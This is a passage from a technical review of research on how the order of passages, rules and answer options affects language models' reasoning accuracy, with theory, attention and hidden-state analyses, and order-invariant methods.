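However, these questions don't require a chain. The person at the front never stands behind anyone, so a single statement about that person is enough to answer. Both orders were also random, so the test couldn't show an advantage for forward order. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) found that the more accurate of 16 small models represented different rule orders more distinctly, so accurate models need not ignore order internally.

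Order effects have therefore persisted into 2026, at least in open reasoning models. None of these newer tests compares forward with backward order on long proofs, so we don't know whether the strongest current models still lose 20 or 30 points. Rerunning the 2024 problems on a current model at several levels of reasoning effort would show whether it does. The proofs would probably need many more than 12 rules, since GPT-4-turbo scored 96.5% at that length in forward order.

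### Why passages show smaller effects

PaLM 2-L lost 30.5 points on 12-rule proofs in backward order, while the fine-tuned causal models that Huang and colleagues tested on MuSiQue lost about 4 points on average compared with forward order. One difference is the length of the chain, since MuSiQue questions have only two to four hops. GPT-4-turbo showed no loss on four-rule proofs, even with ten distracting rules (97.0% forward, 98.0% backward).

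A rough calculation shows how small errors add up. If each step of a proof succeeds independently with probability s, a proof with n steps succeeds with probability sⁿ. PaLM 2-L's scores on 12-rule proofs then imply

s = 0.880^(1/12) ≈ 0.989 in forward order and s = 0.575^(1/12) ≈ 0.955 in backward order.

Over two steps, the same success rates would give 97.9% and 91.2%, a gap of 6.7 points. GPT-4-turbo's scores would give a two-step gap of 2.3 points. These gaps are similar in size to many of those found when passages are shuffled. They are probably overestimates, because the same calculation predicts a 4-point loss for GPT-4-turbo on four-rule proofs, where it had none. A model that shows only a small effect of passage order may therefore still be reasoning over a short chain.

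The other main difference is that a valid proof needs every one of its rules, whereas reading-comprehension models can answer many HotpotQA questions from one passage, which dilutes any effect of order on the overall score. Proofs are also scored more strictly, since one invented fact makes a proof invalid, while a HotpotQA answer can be correct even if the model invented a fact along the way.

Results from weaker models provide some evidence that shortcuts matter as well as chain length. Gemini 1.0 Pro lost 19.5 points on four-rule proofs, but the causal models that Huang and colleagues prompted to reason step by step lost less than 1 point on average on MuSiQue. The models and scoring differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap suggests that ordinary reading questions require less step-by-step chaining than even a short proof.

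An experimenter could test this by writing passages about invented people, with questions that take 2 to 12 hops and require every passage to answer. If the gap between forward and backward order grew with the number of hops, as it does for proofs, the small effects on existing datasets would be partly due to their short chains. If the gap stayed small for long chains, models would seem to handle facts in passages differently from rules in a list.

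## What attention, hidden states and theory show about order

Shuffling tests compare only a model's answers, so they can't show where inside the model an effect of order begins. Some researchers have therefore worked out how the causal mask and position encoding distribute influence across positions in the input, regardless of the text. Others have measured how attention and internal vectors change when the same passages are reordered.

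### Why earlier tokens gain influence

In a three-token example, token 1 stands for the tournament report, token 2 for the passage on Hield, and token 3 for the question, after which the model writes its answer. If each token divides its attention evenly between itself and all earlier tokens, token 3's vector is an equal mixture of all three after one layer.

In the second layer, token 3 averages vectors that are already mixtures. Token 1's vector is still pure, token 2's is half token 1, and token 3's is one-third token 1. Token 1's share of the result is therefore

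(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 61%

Token 2's share is 28% and token 3's is 11%. Token 1 gains because its content can reach token 3 by three routes: in the first layer, in the second, or through token 2. Token 2's content has two routes and token 3's has one. After ten layers, token 1's share would be 99.8%.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. With a causal mask and no position encoding, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, and every other token's share shrinks exponentially. The proof covers a simplified network with one attention head per layer, no feed-forward layers and no residual connections, which in real transformers add each token's old vector to its new one. It also assumes bounds on the matrices that produce the attention scores and on the product of the matrices that transform the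 content. These bounds keep every permitted attention weight above some positive minimum.

Position encodings can have the opposite effect, favouring nearby tokens. ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens. RoPE, which the Llama and Qwen models use, rotates the vectors that determine attention by an angle that grows with position. Wu and colleagues show that under certain conditions RoPE also favours nearby tokens, though much more weakly than ALiBi.

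The table extends the three-token example. Each row gives each token's share of token 3's final vector. The distance penalty halves a token's weight for each step back, and the residual version keeps half of the old vector in every layer.

| Model | Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask only | 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Causal mask only | 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Causal mask only | 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |
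| With distance penalty | 1 | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| With distance penalty | 2 | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| With distance penalty | 3 | 48% | 33% | 19% |
| With residual connections | 1 | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| With residual connections | 2 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| With residual connections | 3 | 45% | 25% | 30% |

With the distance penalty, the nearest token has the most influence after one layer, but the first token has the most after three. Wu and colleagues derive the same trade-off for longer inputs. If m is the penalty per token and the network has t + 1 layers, the most influential token is about t / (eᵐ − 1) places back. For m = 0.8, the value in their experiments, each extra layer moves this position about 0.8 tokens further back.

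They also trained small networks to look up one of eight labelled items, placing the correct item in each position equally often. Deeper networks favoured early items more strongly under every position encoding tested, as the theory predicts.

#### Residual connections and the U-shape

Real models don't put all their weight on the first token, and residual connections help explain why. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, model each layer as

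R = (1 − λ)I + λA

where A holds the attention weights (adjusted for RoPE models to reflect the content that attention passes on), I leaves every token unchanged, and λ is the strength of attention in that layer. If the values of λ add up to a finite total over infinitely many layers, later tokens keep some influence. If the total is infinite, the first token still takes over. At ordinary depths, the mask favours early tokens and the residual connections favour late ones, which often produces a U-shape, as in the last two rows of the table.

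To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues measured how strongly a small change to each input token affects a model's next-word prediction. They compared the measured and predicted profiles in 30 combinations of model and text collection, on a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (largest possible mismatch). The average mismatch was 0.62 without residual connections, 0.60 with λ fixed at one half, and 0.09 with λ measured separately for each layer. When they strengthened or weakened attention in six models, the theory predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons.

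Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found a U-shaped influence profile in a randomly initialized Qwen2 model. Removing RoPE barely changed the profile. Training increased the ratio between the highest and lowest influence from about 100 to about 1,000 and added sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents.

A model needs only enough influence from a passage to find the answer in it, so weaker influence doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. Chowdhury calls the loss of information in the middle "a structural inevitability", but Qwen3-32B is also a causal transformer, and its English accuracy hardly changed when Li and colleagues moved the answer passage. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and accuracy open.

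These theories explain position bias better than they explain an advantage for forward order. In them, a passage's influence depends on its position, so they predict the same effect for the Hield question as for a question comparing two bands. Reversing the passages changes where the two facts can first combine but not the number of routes, and none of the theorems establishes which order makes a correct answer more likely.

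### Position without a position encoding

A causal model can learn about order without position encodings. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that such models perform almost as well as ordinary ones across several datasets, model sizes and input lengths, and that they implicitly learn absolute position. Bidirectional models trained without position encodings failed to converge, which suggests that the position information comes from the causal mask.

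A causal transformer without positional encodings could work out a token's position by counting the tokens up to it. If every input begins with the same marker and each token attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens, the marker makes up half of the second token's average and a tenth of the tenth token's. Later layers could work out the token's position from that share. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes a different mechanism, based on the similarity between the vectors of nearby tokens.

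The causal mask doesn't seem to fully replace a position encoding, at least in small networks. Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on data where the right item was always first or last, with equal probability. Networks with a position encoding learned to favour both ends, while those with only a causal mask learned to favour the first position but not the last. The mask may be a better substitute in larger models with residual connections, but these results show that removing the position encoding from a causal reader would not make it permutation-invariant.

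### A U-shape learned from the task

The training data in that experiment also mattered. Networks with position encodings developed a U-shaped accuracy curve only when the right item was sometimes first and sometimes last in the training data, but never in between. They did not develop one when it was always first, always in the middle, always last or equally often in every position.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, examined whether position bias comes from the kinds of recall that training rewards. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, and another was to repeat only the last one to seven words. Models trained on the first task recalled almost everything but tended to start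 at the beginning of the list. Models trained on the second favoured the most recent words. When the GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their accuracy on the full list became U-shaped. The Llama model still recalled nearly the whole list but now started from either end.

They then trained two other architectures on the whole-list task. A recurrent network, which also reads from left to right, strongly favoured the beginning, while the bidirectional T5 was about equally likely to start anywhere. This is evidence that left-to-right processing contributes to the preference for the beginning, although T5 and GPT-2 differ in other ways too.

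In another experiment, Salvatore and colleagues disrupted "attention sinks", early tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning. They randomly dropped attention in the layers where the first token received the most. Recall of the list got worse, especially at the beginning, but didn't change significantly for the last few words. Disrupting attention to other places caused only local damage. Recall of the full list, not just its first word, therefore seems to depend on the sink.

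Architecture and training can both contribute to the U-shape. The GPT-2 models had the same mask and residual connections in every task, but those trained only on the whole-list task recalled words from the middle almost perfectly. The architecture may bias a model towards the ends of its input, but training that rewards recall from all positions equally can largely overcome this. It's less clear how well these results apply to models trained on ordinary text, which doesn't come with a known mix of recall tasks.

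### Can a causal model undo a shuffle?

If a model could first rearrange its passages into a standard order, it would give the same answer for every input order. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified form of this task. The model receives a shuffled sequence and an exact description of the shuffle, and has to restore the original sequence.

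A proof shows that a causal transformer of any depth cannot restore a shuffled sequence to its original order in place. Suppose the original sequence is A, B, C and the model receives B, C, A. To restore the order, the model has to put A in the first position, but that position can't receive information from the third, where A now is. Every shuffle moves at least one item later than its original place, so the problem always arises. More training wouldn't help, because the result holds for any choice of weights.

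The theorem applies to an attention-only transformer with simple position markers and a particular input format. Alur and colleagues also describe two ways around it. Two layers are enough if the causal mask is removed. They are also enough with the mask if blank tokens, whatever their content, follow the input, because those tokens can attend to the entire sequence and hold the restored version. The researchers suggest that written reasoning may help language models partly by providing such extra space.

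The theorem restricts reading-comprehension models less than its title suggests. It rules out restoring shuffled passages in their original places, but a model doesn't have to do that. The question and the model's own output usually come after all the passages, so they can serve as the extra space. A model can also be permutation-invariant without restoring anything. In the one-layer example with even attention, swapping tokens 1 and 2 leaves token 3's vector unchanged.

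### Attention to passages

Huang and colleagues measured how much attention each passage receives while a model writes its answer. For layer l and passage d, their information contribution score is

IC_l(d) = (1 / (|A||H|)) × Σₕ Σₐ Σₜ Attention_l,ₕ(a, t)

where the sums run over all attention heads h in H, all answer tokens a in A, and all tokens t in the passage. In other words, the score adds up the attention that an answer token gives to the passage, then averages over answer tokens and heads. Suppose the answer has two tokens and the layer has two heads. If the tokens give the Hield passage 50% and 30% of their attention in one head and 10% each in the other, its score is (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.25.

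When Qwen2.5 7B answered a MuSiQue question correctly, it gave the most attention to the passage for the last hop, which contains the answer. Its attention was spread more evenly when it answered incorrectly. In those cases, without fine-tuning, the most-attended distractor received almost as much attention as the supporting passages. That distractor was usually the last passage in the input.

Huang and colleagues then shuffled each question's passages 20 times and recorded the peak score, the highest that any single passage received, for each ordering. The median peak was 2.22 for correct answers and 1.72 for incorrect ones. These numbers exceed 1, the maximum for one layer under the formula, so they must combine layers or use another scale. Keeping the answer from the ordering with the highest peak for each question raised accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%. Using the ordering with the lowest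 peak would have given a little over half that accuracy.

Unlike the best-worst gap, this selection doesn't use the correct answers, so a working system could apply it. The gain of 5.1 points is well beyond what chance would produce over 2,417 questions, but it doesn't show that strong attention causes correct answers. The orderings with the highest peaks tended to have the last-hop passage near the end of the input, next to the question, so choosing by peak score may work mainly because it picks orderings that put the answer in a favourable place. Comparing only orderings with the last-hop passage in the same place would separate the two explanations. A majority vote over the 20 answers would also be a useful baseline, because combining several attempts can improve accuracy without attention scores.

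#### Correcting attention for position

In *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared raw attention with attention corrected for position. The documents in their task totaled about 28,000 tokens, and one document contained the answer. They sorted the documents by the attention each received, with the most-attended last, and asked the model to answer again. An automated research system designed and ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper, with human review.

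| Method | Llama 2 7B (32K) | YaRN Llama 2 7B (64K) |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One sort by raw attention | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One sort by corrected attention | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five sorts by raw attention | 95.5% | 70.7% |

For the first model, sorting by raw attention moved the right document close to the end. The second model's attention strongly favoured recent text. Correcting for this helped, but closed only 37% of the gap between sorting once and sorting five times. Tang and colleagues chose the correction's settings on the test questions, so even 37% may be too high. Attention therefore reflects both a document's relevance and its position, and a simple correction doesn't fully separate the two.

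Individual attention heads can help separate the effects of position from those of content. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) call a head positional if its attention depends only on position, and symbolic if it depends only on content. They proved that a head can be both only if it spreads its attention evenly over the earlier tokens. To classify real heads, they gave models a list of people and their favourite colours, swapped blocks of the list, and checked whether the attention moved with the content.

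If the Hield and Nuggets passages in a reader's input were swapped, a symbolic head that had attended to the Hield passage would still attend to it, while a positional head would now attend to the Nuggets passage. The models had both kinds of head. Symbolic heads mostly relied on the slowly rotating parts of RoPE, and positional heads on faster ones. By restricting which parts of RoPE a small one-head model could use, the researchers could make it succeed or fail at tasks that depended on position or on content. This is causal evidence, but it comes from a model far simpler than the readers in shuffling tests.

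#### Attention and use

Even a symbolic head's attention to a passage doesn't prove that the model uses that passage for reasoning. When Huang and colleagues deleted the first-hop passage, accuracy on two-hop questions often fell, but attention to the last-hop passage didn't change. High attention to the Hield passage therefore wouldn't show whether the model had connected Hield to the tournament.

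Low attention doesn't prove that a passage is unused, either. In forward order, the vectors for "Sacramento Kings" can include information from the tournament report. An answer token that attends only to those words could still receive that information, even though the tournament report would get a low attention score.

### Hidden states across 120 orders

Another approach compares the model's internal vectors, or hidden states. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang and colleagues put five retrieved passages in all 120 orders and saved the last input token's vector from every layer, which reflects everything the model has processed before it begins its answer.

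They grouped the 120 vectors by similarity. For vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, the similarity is

Aᵢⱼ = exp(−(1 − cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)) / σ)

where cos is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and σ controls how quickly the similarity falls. A method called spectral clustering then divides the vectors into groups with high internal similarity. From each group, the researchers took the vector nearest the centre, found the answer the model gave from it, and checked how well this matched the other answers in the group. The table gives the average F1 score for 10,000 questions from Natural Questions:

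| Model | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77.9 | 79.6 | 86.6 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.3 | 81.3 | 82.2 | 83.9 |

Orders that led to different answers were more clearly separated in deeper layers, and the number of groups tended to grow with depth. Zhang and colleagues interpret the groups as different lines of reasoning and attribute order sensitivity to instability in that reasoning.

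A simpler explanation is that the groups reflect the answer the model is about to give. The model calculates the first word of its answer directly from the last layer's vector, so if one order leads to "Sacramento" and another to "Denver", those vectors have to differ. This is true whether the model reasoned in two different ways or just guessed between two teams.

The scores in the table also need a baseline. If 90% of a question's orders give one answer and 10% give another, two randomly chosen orders agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), even without any meaningful groups. The clustering method always produces at least two groups, even when all 120 answers are the same. The rise between layer 8 and the last layer is more informative than the high scores, because the answers being compared don't change between layers. The rise suggests that the difference between answers becomes clearer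 as processing continues, but it doesn't show why.

An experimenter could test whether the hidden states reflect different lines of reasoning by looking only at passage orders that give the same answer. If the vectors still formed separate groups, and these corresponded to different ways of using the passages, the groups would reflect more than the answer the model is about to give. Multi-hop questions would suit this test better than Natural Questions.

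### Encoding order without depending on it

Hidden states can differ between orders even when the answer doesn't. Tao studied this with short chains of numerical rules. For example, F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 give G(F(3)) = −2, while other rules, such as F(5) = 9 and G(9) = 4, are distractors. The task had three versions, with two or three steps and four or seven distracting chains. Each version had 100 problems, shown in the same 50 orders. The 16 models had one to eight billion parameters, and each gave one answer per prompt.

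Tao averaged the hidden states of all prompt tokens before the model answered, then calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each layer:

SNR = variation between orders / variation within orders

To find the variation between orders, Tao averaged the vectors of all 100 problems for each order and measured how far apart these averages were. The variation within orders is how much the problems differ when their rules are in the same order. For example, suppose each hidden state is a single number, and two problems give 3 and 5 in one order and 7 and 9 in another. The averages are 4 and 8, each 2 away from the overall average of 6, so the variation between orders is 2² = 4. Each problem is 1 away from its order's average, so the variation within orders is 1² = 1, and the ratio is 4.

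If accurate models simply ignored the order of the rules, they should have had low ratios. Instead, the more accurate models tended to have higher ones:

| Task | Correlation with accuracy | After adjusting for model size |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps, four distracting chains | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Two steps, seven distracting chains | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Three steps, four distracting chains | 0.62 | 0.47 |

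The last adjusted correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The others may also be less certain than they look, because many of the 16 models belong to the same families. A ratio can also be high either because a model separates orders more widely or because it represents different problems more similarly, which reduces the denominator.

The "order-invariant answers" in the paper's title are the correct answers, which stay the same when the rules are reordered. Tao measured average accuracy, which can hide changes in individual answers. The study therefore shows that accurate models still encode order, but it doesn't show that order has no effect on their answers.

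A model can encode the order of the passages without its answer depending on that order. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, one for the answer and one for the order, and the last layer uses only the first. If a model's answer does change with order, the model must have represented the difference somewhere. A test that detects order in the hidden states therefore shows only that the answer could depend on it.

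Encoding order may even be useful, because a model needs position information to read "F(3) = 7", and that same information shows which rule came first. Tao's averages could reflect this superficial information rather than a representation of how the rules connect.

### Changing the model's internal states

Researchers have to change an internal state to show that it affects the answer. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) makes this point about probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to predict a property from a model's internal states. A successful classifier shows that the states contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

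Activation patching is a more direct test. As *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) explains, the experimenter runs a model on two versions of a prompt and saves its internal states for the version that produces the desired behaviour. The experimenter then reruns the other version, replacing some of its states with the saved ones. If the behaviour returns, those states help to cause it. The study applied this method to multiple-choice questions, changing either the correct option's symbol or its content.

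*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) replaces the outputs of groups of attention heads at the last input token. For each group, it tests whether the replacement removes an effect of the evidence and whether it can restore one. Replacing the heads together also captures effects that depend on several of them, which testing one head at a time could miss.

There is also some causal evidence for position bias. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) identifies parts of the hidden state that rise or fall steadily with a token's position and finds that they contribute to position bias. The most relevant interventions for order in multi-document inputs are still changes to attention. Ok and Lee blocked attention between the answer options and the passage, and Huang and colleagues retrained readers without the causal mask.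 No published study appears to have patched internal states between forward and backward orders of the same supporting passages.

The experimenter could do this with the Hield question by comparing the order "tournament, Hield, Nuggets player" with "Nuggets player, Hield, tournament". The tournament and Nuggets passages would need to be the same length so that every word about Hield stays in the same position. Suppose the model answers "Sacramento Kings" in the first order and "Denver Nuggets" in the second. The experimenter would then copy the vectors of the Hield passage from the first run into the second. If the answer changed to "Sacramento Kings", information from the earlier text in those vectors would help explain the advantage of forward order.

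That earlier text includes the tournament report in the first run and the Nuggets passage in the second, so either could be responsible. To tell them apart, the experimenter could use the first order again and block only the Hield passage's attention to the tournament report, while still letting the question attend to both passages. If accuracy over many such questions fell to its backward-order level, the early connection between the two facts would account for the advantage. If accuracy barely changed, the advantage would have to come from something else, such as the new position of the tournament report.

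## What happens when readers are built or trained to ignore order

Making a reader ignore order can also show how order affected its accuracy. Suppose a reader answers 60% of questions correctly in forward order and 56% in backward order, an average of 58%. If an order-invariant version scores 58%, order had only been changing which questions the reader got right. A score of 56% or less would suggest that forward order had helped the reader connect the passages. A score above 60% would suggest that the ordinary reader had lacked something in both orders. However, most of these methods also give the model input unlike its training text, which can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to order.

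### Changing masks and positions

Fusion-in-Decoder, introduced by Izacard and Grave in 2020, is an early design of this kind. Its encoder processes each passage separately, together with a copy of the question, so no passage can affect another's vectors. The decoder, which writes the answer, then attends to the vectors of all the passages at once. Because each passage starts at the same position in its own encoder run, the reader is exactly invariant to passage order, provided the decoder's attention also ignores where each passage's vectors are in the joined list. Izacard and Grave tested it mainly on questions that need only one passage, and accuracy kept rising as they added retrieved passages, up to 100.

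Set-Based Prompting, introduced in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024), achieves something similar in ordinary causal models without retraining them. It changes both the mask and the positions. Each token in a passage can attend only to the text before the first passage and to earlier tokens in its own passage. Every passage also starts at the same position number. If ten tokens of instructions come before passages of 100, 80 and 120 tokens, all three passages start at position 11. The question starts at position 131, just after the longest passage ends, and can attend to everything before it.

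Attention takes a weighted average, so order can affect the result only through the weights and the set of permitted tokens. After these two changes, neither depends on the order of the passages, so each layer, and therefore the whole model, gives the same output for every order.

PINE, the method introduced in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also needs no retraining, but it lets passages attend to each other in both directions. Attention within a passage stays causal. To assign positions, PINE first calculates how strongly each passage attends to the others without position encoding, adjusting for length. It then numbers the passages as if the current one came last and its best match came just before it. The order might be Nuggets player, tournament, Hield for tokens in the Hield passage, and Nuggets player, Hield, tournament for tokens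 in the tournament passage. These rankings depend only on content, so PINE is exactly invariant too.

| Method | Attention between passages | Positions | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | None in the encoder | Same start for every passage | Exact, if the decoder ignores list position |
| Set-Based Prompting | Blocked | Same start for every passage | Exact |
| PINE | Two-way | Ranked by content | Exact |
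| Fine-tuning with a bidirectional mask | Two-way | Unchanged | Not exact |

Rounding makes a long sum on a computer depend slightly on the order of addition. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports a test of this with LLaVA, a model that takes text and images. The researchers used blocked attention and shared starting positions for the answer options of 75 questions, and ran each question with its options in all 24 orders. The share of questions with the same answer in every order rose from 49.3% to 93.3% at the usual 16-bit precision. It reached 100% at 32-bit precision, or at 16-bit precision with a fixed order of addition.

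### Accuracy without order

McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared Set-Based Prompting with all 24 orders of the answer options in MMLU. For the Llama 2 models, the method's accuracy was within or above the middle half of the 24 ordinary scores. For Llama 3, it was about as low as in the worst order. In a test with ten documents, one of which contained the answer, the method worked best when the researchers divided the documents into a few groups, kept the order within each group and made only the groups interchangeable. They suggest that full invariance makes the input too different from the training data.

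Training with the new mask and positions should remove that part of the loss. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly the same design, called "tree attention", on small models that choose among given options in a single pass. Applying tree attention to an already trained model lowered average accuracy on seven datasets from 67.9% to 66.8%, but a model trained with it scored 67.9%. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (Brown and McIlroy, 2025) also reports that fine-tuning with Set-Based Prompting improves accuracy on multiple-choice tests. So on these tasks, models trained this way didn't need the order of the options.

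For passages, the best evidence comes from PINE. On the 2023 lost-in-the-middle questions, Llama 3 70B with PINE scored 1.2 points above its average under ordinary inference with 10 passages, and 2.0 points below it with 20. Order had therefore mostly shifted accuracy from some placements of the answer to others, without raising the average. With 20 passages, PINE took about eight times as long as ordinary inference, although Wang and colleagues had not optimised their code.

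PINE also improved accuracy on the rearranged arithmetic problems from the 2024 study of premise order, by 12.6% for a 7B Qwen1.5 model and 5.3% for the 110B version. These gains don't show that ignoring order works better than reading a problem in an average order, since the test uses orders chosen partly because they made a model fail.

Average accuracy across three multimodal models and eight tests stayed at 63.3% with shared positions, but the share of questions answered correctly in every order rose from 53.3% to 62.5%. The models had previously answered some questions correctly in only some orders. With shared positions, they answered many of these correctly in every order and others incorrectly in every order.

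### Does blocking attention break the chain?

Answer options rarely depend on each other, but the tournament report and the Hield passage do. When attention between them is blocked, the vectors for "Sacramento Kings" contain nothing from the tournament report, and the vectors for Hield's name in the report contain nothing about his team. The model can first combine the two facts in the tokens after the passages. The question's tokens could take in Hield's name in one layer and use it to find his team in a later one. A longer chain would need more such steps, unless the model generates intermediate results as text. In Fusion-in-Decoder, the decoder has to combine the facts.

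Neither the Set-Based Prompting nor the PINE experiments include multi-hop reading questions, so the evidence on blocking is indirect. The table gives accuracy on three other tasks with two pieces of input. In the first, from the PINE study, a model picks the better of two answers to a reasoning problem, and guessing would give 50%. The other two come from the 2026 work on shared positions.

| Task | Model | Ordinary attention | Blocked | Two-way |
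|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | Llama 3 8B | 65.3 | 56.5 | 73.4 |
| Choose the better answer | Qwen1.5 7B | 59.3 | 53.4 | 63.0 |
| Answer a question about a picture | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 79.3 | 56.5 | 79.9 |
| Answer a question about a picture | InternVL3.5 4B | 77.4 | 53.9 | 71.8 |
| Answer a question about a picture | LLaVA 7B | 53.8 | 38.8 | 35.5 |
| Compare two pictures of books | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 61.4 | 84.0 | Not tested |
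| Compare two pictures of books | InternVL3.5 4B | 52.9 | 80.4 | Not tested |

Blocking attention between a picture and its question lowered accuracy by an average of 15.9 points over two datasets, and two-way attention recovered 10.7 of those points. But blocking attention between two pictures of books raised accuracy, even though the task was to compare them. This may be because the block between the books did not separate either picture from the question. The earlier block did, and only a short marker and the answer came after both the picture and the question.

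Liu and colleagues found a similar contrast with answer options. When they encoded each option without access to the question, accuracy fell by 7.4 points on average and from 68.0% to 44.4% on questions with a negation ("which is not ..."). Tree attention also isolates the options from each other but lets them attend to the question, and it did not reduce accuracy after training.

When a question draws on two supporting passages, the reader needs the first fact to know which second fact matters. Huang and colleagues found that bidirectional fine-tuning raised accuracy on MuSiQue in all eight models, which suggests that extra attention across the input helps with such chains. But their mask also allowed two-way attention within each passage, so the gain may not come from links between passages.

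Blocking attention also hurts on questions that need only one passage, such as the lost-in-the-middle questions, where the versions with blocked attention did much worse than PINE. A loss on multi-hop questions would therefore not be enough to show that blocking had broken the chain between passages. An experimenter could test this by fine-tuning one reader with blocked attention and another with two-way attention, using order-independent positions in both. If blocking hurt more on questions like the Hield one than on comparisons and single-passage questions, the lack of direct attention between linked passages would probably be the reason.

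### Training on many orders

Training can reduce order sensitivity without changing the model's structure, though it doesn't guarantee invariance. The simplest method is to shuffle the passages during training. In *End-to-End Beam Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a retriever that selects passages one hop at a time, and trained DeBERTa to read them. The reader scored 66.9 F1 on MuSiQue when they shuffled the passages in training and 64.3 when they didn't.

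In the 2019 experiment, by contrast, BERT did worse with random order than with forward order, but in the random-order condition the test passages were shuffled too. The newer system's readers received passages in the order the retriever picked them, which doesn't always follow the chain, so a learned position cue could mislead them. Shuffling also varies the input on each of the 12 passes through the training data, which can reduce overfitting even if order has no meaning for the task.

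Liu and colleagues ran a control for repeated training. They measured the difference between a model's average accuracy and the share of questions it answered correctly in every tested order:

| Training | Average accuracy | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 67.9 | 10.4 |
| Four passes, same order each time | 67.1 | 14.2 |
| Four passes, new order each time | 67.7 | 9.5 |

Shuffling the answer options over four passes barely improved on a single pass. It looks more useful when compared with the other four-pass model, but much of that benefit came from offsetting the harm of repeating the same inputs. Shuffling passages could have a different effect.

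#### Preferring the answer that survives reordering

In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang and colleagues went further and used a model's own answers under different orders as training data. They generated one answer from each group of similar hidden states across the 120 passage orders. What they did next depended on the answers:

- If all were correct, they left the question out.
- If some were correct, they trained the model to prefer its most frequent correct answer to its most frequent wrong one.
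- If all were wrong but the passages contained the answer, they trained it to prefer that answer to "I don't know".
- If all were wrong and the answer was absent, they trained it to prefer "I don't know" to its most frequent wrong answer.

They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

L = −log σ(β [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])

Here a is the preferred answer and b is the rejected one. π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give an answer, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. If training doubles the probability of "Sacramento Kings" and halves that of "Denver Nuggets", the expression in square brackets equals log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39, and the loss falls. Because the passages appear in different orders across the training inputs, the model learns to give the preferred answer for more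 than one order.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. An output counts as correct if it contains an accepted answer.

| Training | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.8 | 30.7 |
| Standard DPO | 44.8 | 36.0 |
| Stable-RAG | 48.1 | 38.9 |

Standard DPO, without the comparison across orders, accounts for 5.2 of the 8.2 points gained on HotpotQA. With a different retriever, it did slightly better than Stable-RAG on that dataset (30.4% against 29.5%). Training across orders therefore helped on some tests, but by less than the total gain suggests. HotpotQA is also a weak test of chains here, because a single search often fails to find both supporting passages.

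The trained model was still far from invariant to passage order. The perturbation success rate on Natural Questions fell from 50.8% to 28.3% when the answer passage was fixed in first place, but only from 84.4% to 73.0% when it was fixed in fifth.

#### Learning from a better position

Distillation trains one model to imitate another. Pos2Distill, which Zhang and colleagues ran as a comparison, uses it to teach a model to handle passages in less favourable positions the way it handles those in favourable ones. Shuffling the passages then lowered HotpotQA accuracy by 0.6 points, compared with 1.4 for Stable-RAG. But Pos2Distill's accuracy in the original order was also lower, at 32.7%. Making a model consistent across positions doesn't correct answers it gets wrong even when the passages are in the best positions.

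The study of shared positions used distillation to repair accuracy after changing the model's structure. The teacher was the original model, with its usual mask and one order of options. The student had shared positions and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the options. With about 1,600 training questions for each type of mask, average accuracy rose from 63.3% to 66.2%, compared with 63.3% for the original models. The extra practice with multiple-choice questions may have contributed to this gain. Distilling into a student with ordinary positions would show how much of it depended on the new structure.

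### Correcting or combining the answers

Some methods adjust a model's outputs without changing the model. If a model is biased toward certain positions regardless of the question, an experimenter can estimate that bias and divide it out of the probabilities. Liu and colleagues found that one correction of this kind raised the worst-case loss from 10.4 to 12.5 points, and another left it unchanged. They conclude that most of the order sensitivity in their baseline was specific to each question, since both corrections could remove only a bias shared by all questions.

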